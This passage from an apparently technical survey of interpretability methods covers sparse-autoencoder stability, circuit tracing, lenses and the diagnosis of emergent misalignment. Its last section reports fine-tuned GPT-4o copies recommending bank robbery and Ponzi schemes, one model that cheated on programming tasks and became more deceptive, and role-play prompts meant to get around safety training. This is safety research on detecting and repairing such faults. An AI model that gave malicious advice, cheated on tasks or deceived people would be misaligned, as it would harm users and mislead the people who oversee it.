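- Matching rule: Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, whereas Paulo and Belrose required the encoder weights to match too. It hardly matters that Paulo and Belrose gave each feature a separate partner. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried this, about 98% of the matched features were the same.
- Model and location: one study used the residual stream of GPT-2, and the other used the output of a perceptron layer in Pythia-160M. Layers also differ within one model. At layer 4 of GPT-2, 22% of features almost never recurred, compared with 3% at layer 10.
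- Dictionary size: Paulo and Belrose used 32,768 features for Pythia-160M and about 131,000 for Llama, and found that larger dictionaries overlap less. Gerasimov and colleagues found that this depends on the network. When they increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share that recurred in nearly every run only fell from 45% to 43% for GPT-2's layer 7. For Pythia-160M's layer 7, it fell from 51% to 32%.

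Sparsity also affects feature stability. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56% when 128 could, and almost none when 256 could. No experiment has varied the factors that differ between the two main studies one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. A recurrence rate reported without these details is of little use to someone planning to train an SAE.

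### Whether the unstable features matter

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the features contribute by setting some of them to zero and passing the reconstruction back into GPT-2. Unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing stable features still harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing unstable ones.

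Stable and unstable features also respond to different kinds of text. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time (for example, 'the substring "Tor" at the start of words'), compared with 11% for stable features. Descriptions of stable features more often mentioned phrases such as "no longer".

The main directions spanned by the unstable features in one SAE also accounted well for the unstable features in the others, much as both dictionaries in the French example describe the same plane. This suggests the unstable features were not simply noise. To test whether crowding into a small space could make features unstable, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. SAEs almost always recovered the other 80, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared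 only about 25% of the time. This shows that crowding is enough to make features unstable, but not that it is the cause in GPT-2.

A recurring subspace would be a useful unit for an engineer comparing two versions of a network, but the one in GPT-2 is too large to label or to remove to correct one fault. By the measure that Gerasimov and colleagues used, the unstable features take up the equivalent of roughly 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones.

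Coarser findings can recur even when individual features don't. *PhysSAE* (2026) applied SAEs to networks that solve physics equations. Matched features from different SAE seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35. However, the paper's measure of where causal effects were concentrated stayed stable across different network seeds.

### Features that only look important

An engineer with 16,384 features to examine will probably start with the most important ones. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked features by how much a language model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

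Delisle and Tan traced this to a few extremely large activations that many language models produce. These lie mostly along one direction, which accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models they studied. An SAE could represent this direction with one entry that points the same way, or with several that point partly that way and whose other components cancel out.

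For example, suppose the large activation is (6, 0). One entry with the direction (1, 0) and an activation of 6 reproduces it. So do two entries with an activation of 5 each:

$$5 \times (0.6, 0.8) + 5 \times (0.6, -0.8) = (3, 4) + (3, -4) = (6, 0)$$

Setting the second entry to zero leaves (3, 4). This removes half the real signal and gives the second unit an activation of 4 that the network never produced. In four models, Delisle and Tan found that removing only the part outside the main direction caused 88% to 100% of the damage. The features therefore appeared important largely because the SAE had balanced them against each other, and an engineer who trusted the ranking would be studying a flaw in the SAE.

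Delisle and Tan's result is compatible with the finding that stable features matter more on average. The features that shared the main direction made up only about 1% of each dictionary. Across all features, they found that the more important ones tended to be slightly more reproducible.

The same direction distorts the usual measure of an SAE's quality, the share of variance it reconstructs. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs reconstructed 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction, where most of the differences between texts presumably lie.

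Delisle and Tan's main remedy was to subtract this direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that matched across runs from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It did much less for the dictionary as a whole, where only 44–68% of features matched. Another remedy was to penalise the sum of the code's activations. This favours the single entry in the example, because its activation is 6 while the pair's add up to 10. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the share of the top 50 features that matched from 6% to 95% and hardly changed the reconstruction.

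### No correct dictionary size

Even if every seed gave the same features, an engineer would still have to decide how many to look for. Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries. They added entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction again. If it improved, the entry had supplied information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, which was now included twice.

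Small dictionaries were incomplete. Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary with 768 entries, including an entry for the phrase "make sure".

Larger dictionaries often split or combine concepts instead of adding new ones. For example, if a network represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six entries can describe a blue square with "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can give every combination its own entry and use only one at a time. If "blue" is (1, 0) and "square" is (0, 1), the two separate entries have a total activation of 2, while a "blue square" entry with the direction (0.71, 0.71) needs only 1.41. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower for the combined entry, even though it contains no new information.

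Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries. The second SAE split an entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, astronomy and "German". Given descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second SAE captured only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts omit much of what distinguishes each entry.

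The entries an engineer needs to edit therefore depend on the size of the dictionary she trained. If she wants to weaken everything related to Germany, she might find a single entry to change in a small dictionary, but in a large one, some of the relevant information may be in the "Einstein" entry and hundreds of others.

The text used to train the SAE can also matter. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite a case in which researchers used chat data to identify a feature for refusing requests. The feature failed to generalise when they gave the same model ordinary web text.

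### Good descriptions of untrained networks

People often judge SAEs by whether their features have clear descriptions. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether clear descriptions show that a network has learned anything. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and had a language model describe the features. They then marked words in new text and asked a language model, which knew only the feature's description, whether the marks showed where the feature was active.

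In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones. Scores did drop almost to chance when Heap and colleagues fed the trained model random noise in place of each word, so the test can detect some differences.

Descriptions of features in random networks, such as 'active on the word "bank"', can be quite accurate, because an untrained network still passes on some information about which word it received. Features in the random networks tended to respond to just one or a few words in every layer, whereas those in the trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. An engineer who reads a list of sensible descriptions should therefore check how many of them describe more than a response to single words.

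Recurrence is a better test here. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2. Its features could still get high scores for their descriptions, but a far smaller share recurred in nearly every run.

### Choosing between a probe and an SAE

If an engineer knows which property she wants to monitor and has labelled examples, a probe is usually safer than an SAE. One reason is feature absorption, a fault that Chanin and colleagues described in 2025. An SAE may have one feature for words that start with "s" and another for the word "short". The "short" feature can take over part of the "starts with s" feature's direction, so that the "starts with s" feature does not activate on "short". An alarm based on the "starts with s" feature would then miss "short", even though the feature's description is right for most other words.

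Researchers detect absorption by looking for inputs that a linear probe catches but the SAE feature for the same property misses, which in effect makes the probe the standard. The probe has some advantage because it was trained on labels for exactly this property, but that doesn't matter to an engineer who already has the labels. Barez and colleagues likewise advise that supervised methods may be more reliable for specific concepts, and treat SAEs as tools for exploration.

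SAEs are more useful than probes when nobody knows what to look for. An engineer could compare the features active on a model's correct and incorrect answers, notice that the incorrect ones often activate a feature for legal citations, and collect examples to train a probe for such citations. She would still need an intervention to find out whether the citations cause the errors.

### Making dictionaries more stable

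The simplest remedy for seed dependence is to change how the SAE enforces sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features.

| Type of SAE | Active features | Variance reconstructed | Features in nearly every run | Features in almost no other run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on the sum | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
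| HierarchicalTopK (one dictionary for several values of $k$) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the types with more stable features reconstructed the activations less well. Training TopK SAEs for longer made their features more stable, but only up to a point. Even after 10 billion tokens, about 8% of features almost never recurred.

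Pooling features from several SAEs avoids most of this trade-off. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that had reappeared most often. They put these into a new SAE, which after brief training reconstructed nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. The method needed only a fairly small number of source SAEs.

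On standard benchmarks, the pooled SAE's features were slightly easier to describe and slightly better at detecting known concepts when used one at a time. The pooled SAE did slightly worse on two tests of removing chosen information, which are the tests closest to repair work, scoring 0.258 instead of 0.269 and 0.090 instead of 0.107. Pooling also multiplies the compute needed for training, and some of the chosen features became less reproducible during the final training. It leaves out features that rarely recur, by design. One of the unstable features in GPT-2 responded to the surname "Gordon", so a pooled dictionary might well lack the feature someone would need to investigate a fault involving that name.

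An engineer who can train only one SAE may still be able to guess which of its features would recur in other runs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* predicted this from six statistics of a single run, including how much a feature's neighbours in the dictionary crowd it. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the prediction ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a prediction based only on how often features are active.

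All these remedies use similarity of direction to decide whether a feature recurs, but two features can point in similar directions and still affect the network differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes also checking whether removing each feature of a matched pair has the same effect on the output. In the vision model DINOv2, more pairs passed this test at layer 11 than at layer 6. It is still unknown whether the label for one feature in a passing pair also fits the other, which an engineer would need to know before reusing a colleague's labels.

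## Tracing computations and describing internal states in words

A language model completes the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". An engineer checks a well-labelled dictionary of features and sees that the features for Dallas, Texas, capitals and Austin were all active, but she still doesn't know how the model produced this answer. It may have inferred that the state was Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it may have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, in which case the Texas feature was active but made no difference. If the answer had been wrong, she would need to know which had happened, because changing the Texas feature helps only if the model uses it.

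### Copying one state between two runs

Activation patching can settle such questions. The overheated-bearing example swapped only the part of the activations along a probe's direction, but researchers can also copy everything that a unit, layer or attention head outputs. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe three runs:

1. In the clean run, the network processes the original input, and researchers save its activations.
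2. In the corrupt run, it processes a modified input that lacks the property of interest.
3. In the patched run, researchers repeat one of these with a single component's activation copied from the other.

The original bearing network is small enough to patch by hand. Unit A averages load and speed, unit B outputs load minus speed if that is positive, and the estimate is the sum of their outputs. The clean input below has a load of 2 and a speed of 1, and the corrupt input swaps the two values.

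| Run | A | B | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Corrupt | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Corrupt, with A copied from the clean run | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Corrupt, with B copied from the clean run | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

A common way to score the result is

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{y_{\text{patched}} - y_{\text{corrupt}}}{y_{\text{clean}} - y_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

where $y$ is the output. The share is 0 for A and 1 for B, so B accounts for the whole difference between these two inputs. But A still supplies 1.5 of the 2.5. If the corrupt input had been an unloaded, stationary bearing, for which both units output zero, copying A would have restored 60% and copying B 40%. The result therefore depends on which second input the engineer chooses.

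The result can also depend on the direction of copying. Copying a clean activation into the corrupt run tests whether a component is enough to restore the output, while copying a corrupt activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary for the output. For example, if either of two units can set off an alarm by itself, restoring one sets off the alarm, but disabling one changes nothing because the other still sets it off.

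Researchers find a circuit by repeating such tests many times. A program called ACDC tests the connections between components and removes those that affect the output least, until only a small circuit remains.

### From features to a graph

Layers and attention heads do many unrelated jobs, so a circuit made of them can be hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues instead traced how features influence one another. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

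An SAE describes activations at one point in a network, but it doesn't describe how a perceptron layer turns one set of activations into another. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used a transcoder, which takes a perceptron layer's input and imitates its output using a few active features. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the perceptron output at that layer and every later one:

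$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ is the list of feature activations and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the imitation of the perceptron's output. They then built an attribution graph for one prompt at a time:

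1. Run the prompt through the original model, and hold its attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed.
2. Replace the perceptron layers with the transcoder, and add back whatever it got wrong as "error nodes".
3. Calculate how much each active feature directly contributes to each later one and to the output.
4. Prune the nodes and connections that have little influence on the answer.
5. Group features with similar roles by hand.
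6. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Holding so much fixed makes step 3 simple. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is the activation of $s$ times a weight that stays constant for this prompt:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

For example, a "Dallas" feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2 to a "Texas" feature. If a "state" feature contributes 1 and an error node contributes 0.5, the total input to "Texas" is 3.5, so "Dallas" supplies 57% of it.

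The error nodes make the replacement's output identical to the original model's on this prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two compute the answer in the same way. This is why step 6 matters.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku found Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents a graph for the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and "capital" features activated a group of features that promoted naming a capital. Both routes led to features for saying "Austin".

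The results of the interventions mostly agreed with the traced computation. When the researchers inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

They also ran a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, to find the features for California. When they then inhibited "Texas" and activated "California" on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate step. However, the graph also had direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used both routes the engineer was trying to choose between.

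A graph can help explain the effect of an intervention without predicting the exact result. For the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one route that calculated the last digit and others that estimated the total. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

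### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published only successful cases and say that even those capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Without error nodes, the transcoder is a fairly poor substitute for the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model on prompts that the model got right but with less than 80% confidence. The transcoder reproduced the model's most likely next token on only 50% of them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

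In one example graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced through features back to the words of the prompt. The other 39% started at error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation. A more generous score, which includes partial credit for partly explained paths, was 80%. Pruning lowers this second score. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 87%, while the default pruning left 55 nodes and a score of 70%.

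Errors can also be concentrated in the prompts an engineer most needs to understand. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for malware in a prompt with scrambled capitals and misspellings, and the model refused. They couldn't trace what had led to the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training.

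Because the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, they also leave out how the model computes those patterns. When the model correctly chose "(B) 1945" as the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer to a feature for text following "(b)" but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the graphs to explain attention patterns.

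The graphs normally include only active features, but a fault can occur because a feature is inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. If the model invents a fact about someone whose name it merely recognises, an engineer needs to know why the "can't answer" features were off. She can find out by comparing the prompt with one about an unknown person, but only if she already suspects that something is missing.

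Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether influence in the graph predicted what happened when they removed a feature from the original model. The rank correlation between influence and the effect on later features was 0.72. Predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later and much worse for those many layers later. An engineer can therefore use a graph to decide what to test, but not as an exact description of how the model's parts connect. The software library *circuit-tracer* builds such graphs and also lets her set features to chosen values and observe the output.

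### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even an explanation that passes its tests may not be the only one that does. Suppose a network compares two sensors, $x$ and $y$, each of which is either 0 or 1, and sounds an alarm when they disagree. It has four hidden units:

$$P = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-y), \quad Q = \mathrm{ReLU}(y-x), \quad R = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+y), \quad S = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$$

The alarm sounds if $P + Q + R - 2S$ is above 0.5.

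| $x$ | $y$ | $P+Q$ | $R-2S$ | Total | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Units P and Q alone give the right answer every time, and so do R and S alone. The two circuits suggest different algorithms. P and Q check whether either sensor exceeds the other, whereas R and S check whether at least one sensor is on but not both. An engineer who found only P and Q might disable them to silence the alarm, but R and S would still trigger it.

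Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem in trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation, including one with two hidden layers of three units that computed the same function as the alarm. They found several circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. When they started from candidate algorithms and looked for matching internal states, more than one algorithm passed the intervention tests, and a single algorithm could match several places in the network.

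Scientists often accept several explanations of one thing when the explanations have different purposes or levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues held both constant, so that reasoning doesn't apply to their case. They discuss three other responses. Researchers could ask only that an explanation predict behaviour or help people control it, adopt stricter criteria, or require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. The first response suits engineers best, but it doesn't excuse the engineer who disabled P and Q, because her explanation failed to predict what would happen.

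Another response is to count circuits as equivalent if one can perform the other's function. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried this with a task in which a model has to predict "D" after "A B C" if "A B C D" appeared earlier. They chose tokens from four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

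The circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, but connections found with one frequency band also helped with the others. A core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Swapping internal states between bands also indicated that the states were interchangeable. Repeated searches on the same band also gave different circuits, so the differences between bands came at least partly from the search. As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference.

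This looser standard is sensible, but circuits are equivalent only for the inputs someone has tested. If a faulty sensor sends 2 to the alarm while the other sends 1, $P + Q$ is 1 and $R - 2S$ is −1, so the first circuit would sound the alarm and the second would not. The full network's total is 0, so it stays silent.

The way researchers test a circuit can also hide differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from the circuit's components, including those the search removed. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. They recommend testing only the selected connections, repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select.

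### Reading a state as a list of words

Tracing a whole computation takes a lot of work, and sometimes an engineer only wants to know what an internal state contains. The simplest way to find out is the logit lens, which applies a language model's final readout to the state at an earlier layer.

This works fairly well in late layers, but earlier ones may use different directions for the same thing. Suppose the readout's weights are (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "table", and an earlier layer represents a spider as (0, 1), which later layers rotate to (1, 0). The logit lens would decode the earlier state as "table".

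Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for such changes. They measured how a small change to the state at one layer affects the final state, at the same position in the text and at later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

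Here $t$ is a position in the text, $t'$ is the same position or a later one, and $W_U$ contains the readout's weights. The norm function rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the spider example, $J_\ell$ is the rotation that turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), so the lens gives "spider". If $J_\ell$ leaves every vector unchanged, the result is the logit lens.

A state's effect in one prompt partly reflects what the model is doing in that prompt, so averaging across prompts shows which words the state generally makes the model more likely to produce. An older alternative, the tuned lens, trains a conversion for each layer to match the model's output, but Gurnee and colleagues found that it tended to show the answer rather than the intermediate steps.

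Researchers gave Claude models prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model used the "spider" direction to reach its answer, they swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the state alone. For example, if the directions are at right angles and have strengths of 3 and 0.5, the swap makes them 0.5 and 3. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

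Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer, and that the swap did not work merely because the "ant" direction contained some of the answer "6".

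A single replacement can also change the model's answers to several kinds of question. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent. But in a wider test with countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength. Failures were most common when the original concept was weak in the lens, as number words often were.

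Gurnee and colleagues use the name "J-space" for the states that combine a small number of lens directions. They compare it with the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information in the brain available for speech and reasoning, but they take no position on whether language models have experiences. The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variation in activations, yet it had a large effect on reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues split the representations of unspoken concepts into a J-space part and a much larger remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when they prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space.

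The lens gives single tokens, so a concept such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It can show "spider", "legs" and "eight" but not how the model relates them. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and people can't make sense of some later readouts either.

### When a fluent description is wrong

Other methods describe activations in whole sentences. With Patchscopes, which Barez and colleagues include in their survey, researchers copy an activation into a new prompt and have the model explain it. With LatentQA, researchers fine-tune a language model to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder turns an activation into text, then tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Gurnee and colleagues point out that such methods can express relationships that a list of tokens can't, but require more compute and carry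 a greater risk of confabulation, meaning plausible statements with no basis in the activations.

Suppose one of these models receives an activation from the Dallas prompt and writes, "The model has worked out that the city is in Texas." It may have detected only Dallas in the activation and inferred Texas from geography learned in training. An engineer could check by replacing the Texas features in the activation with California features and generating a new description. If the new description still mentions Texas, that detail probably doesn't come from the activation. She could also give another language model the prompt without the activation. If it writes equally good descriptions, she has no evidence that the activation contributed anything.

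A natural-language autoencoder has a partial built-in check, because leaving out important information should make the reconstruction worse. But the description "a French contract about a ship" might allow a good reconstruction even if the contract has nothing to do with ships. To test for this, an engineer would need to delete "about a ship" and see whether the reconstruction gets worse.

A wrong description can fit every example that people have looked at. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors. A unit that activates for "doctor" could represent the profession or the gender, and only the first would suggest that the model chooses masculine words because of someone's job. Distinguishing the two requires examples of female doctors and of men in other jobs. Ameisen and colleagues made a similar mistake when they took a feature for adding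 numbers ending in 6 and 9 to be a feature for any sum ending in 5. Testing 17 + 28 would have exposed the error, because the sum ends in 5 but the numbers end in 7 and 8.

A description of an internal state can also be correct without identifying what caused the output. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever they asked the model to do. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal state, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish despite the same swap. An engineer who wanted to change the language of the continuation would have had to edit something else.

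The lens can miss information that the model uses. When the model continued a passage with regular line breaks, it broke lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers for line length. The numbers appeared only when Gurnee and colleagues asked the model a question that required the count. A word's absence from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

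### One output, a class of outputs and a whole model

Engineers can currently learn the most about single outputs. Lindsey and colleagues say that for a prompt that suits the method, the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours, though interventions to confirm it can take longer. The engineer can then say, for example, that the model identified the right state but retrieved the wrong capital. A lens is quicker and may reveal the intermediate step, but the engineer still needs an intervention to check whether the answer depended on it.

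Explaining a class of outputs, such as every case where a model names the wrong capital, is harder than explaining a single output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) proposes that a circuit for a task should be consistent, meaning that it uses mostly the same parts across examples, and specific, meaning that unrelated tasks use different parts. Circuits made of large components were consistent but not specific, because they contained largely the same perceptron layers for every task. Circuits made of individual units were specific but varied too much between examples.

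Transcoder features don't fully solve this problem either. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", and found no feature active on all of them. An engineer can use a few graphs to form a hypothesis, then test it with the same intervention on many prompts. Gurnee and colleagues report a result of this kind. Their swap produced the intended answer on 70% of the prompts in their set, which supports a claim about most of those prompts but not all of them.

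Researchers can calculate the fixed weights between transcoder features across a whole model without choosing a prompt. But two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together, so many of the strongest connections have no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues got a mostly readable graph when they restricted it to features active on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found the connections hard to understand outside such narrow areas.

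Nobody can yet use these methods to certify that a model has no hidden fault. Lindsey and colleagues write that if they used their graphs to look for a problem and found none, this would be only modest evidence that the model is safe, since they could easily have missed one. Gurnee and colleagues warn that training might reinforce a harmful behaviour until, like the line breaks, it runs automatically and does not appear in the lens.

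## Using inspection to diagnose, repair and update a system

Maintenance usually starts with a fault that someone has already noticed. For example, Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming after they fine-tuned it on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

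In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked inside the model for the cause of the misalignment. Their study covers the diagnosis, the repair and the checks afterwards.

### From bad car advice to a toxic persona

Wang and colleagues first reproduced the fault with other data. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on incorrect advice about one subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. When they asked a copy trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Copies trained on correct advice did not become misaligned. They tested for misalignment with 44 prompts and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

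They then searched for the cause with an SAE that had 2.1 million features for GPT-4o's middle layer:

1. Run the 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, and rank the features by how much their average activation rose.
2. Take 1,000 features with large rises and steer the original model with each one, by adding the feature's direction to the activations. Keep the features that make the model misbehave most while its answers stay coherent.
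3. Subtract the same directions in the misaligned models, and check that they behave better.
4. Read the texts that activate the remaining features most.

This left ten features. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly had only the tenth-largest rise in activation. It responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and to prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by telling it to play a character. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others were related to sarcasm.

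They argue that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. A villain is more likely than a helpful expert to give bad car advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice can therefore reduce the training error by making the model more likely to imitate a villain, and a villain would also recommend robbing a bank.

The steering results support this account, since adding the direction caused the fault and subtracting it suppressed it. They don't quite prove it, because steering can affect several features at once or work through a route the model doesn't normally use, as Barez and colleagues warn. The toxic persona also can't be the whole cause. Steering with it produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. No single feature reproduced the mixture of misbehaviour seen in any of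 the fine-tuned models.

The result seems to hold for other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open-weight models. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and made misaligned models behave almost normally. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. To show that such stories cause the misalignment, someone would have to train a model without them.

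### Repairing the model and checking the repair

Wang and colleagues repaired the copy of the model that had learned from insecure code by training it further on secure code, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, 0.1% of its answers on the 44 prompts still counted as misaligned, and that was one ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned.

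An engineer who repeated only the 44 prompts would probably have approved both repairs, but a wider set of tests showed that the repair was less complete. Every kind of misbehaviour became less common, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The copy repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the copy repaired with secure code. Health advice had mostly suppressed the spread of the fault to other subjects and left more of the original bad behaviour in place.

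The repair didn't use the toxic persona feature. Anyone who noticed the malicious answers could have tried training the model on a few good examples without inspecting its internals. The feature was more useful as a warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the 44 prompts revealed misalignment only once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature's activation had already risen substantially at 5% bad data, when the prompts still showed no misalignment. It also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The prompts showed no misalignment in that model either, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

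This is good evidence that inspection can reveal a problem before an ordinary test does, although it helped that the researchers already knew which feature to watch. To see how they would have done without that knowledge, they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, so someone reading 100 descriptions might well have become suspicious. But that person couldn't have run the steering test without some idea of what misbehaviour to look for. To decide how much activation should count as a warning, they would also need to know how often harmless training produces that much.

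### Changing one stored fact

If the fault is a single wrong fact, an engineer may prefer to edit one weight matrix. The idea comes from evidence that a transformer's perceptron layers can work as a memory, in which one pattern of activations (the key) retrieves another (the value). If $W$ is the matrix that turns keys into values, the layer returns $Wk$ for the key $k$. To make it return a new value $v^*$, she can use

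$$W' = W + (v^* - Wk)\,u^\top, \qquad u \cdot k = 1$$

The condition on $u$ ensures that $W'k = v^*$. For any other key $q$, the edit changes the value by $(v^* - Wk)(u \cdot q)$, so the value stays the same only if $q$ is perpendicular to $u$.

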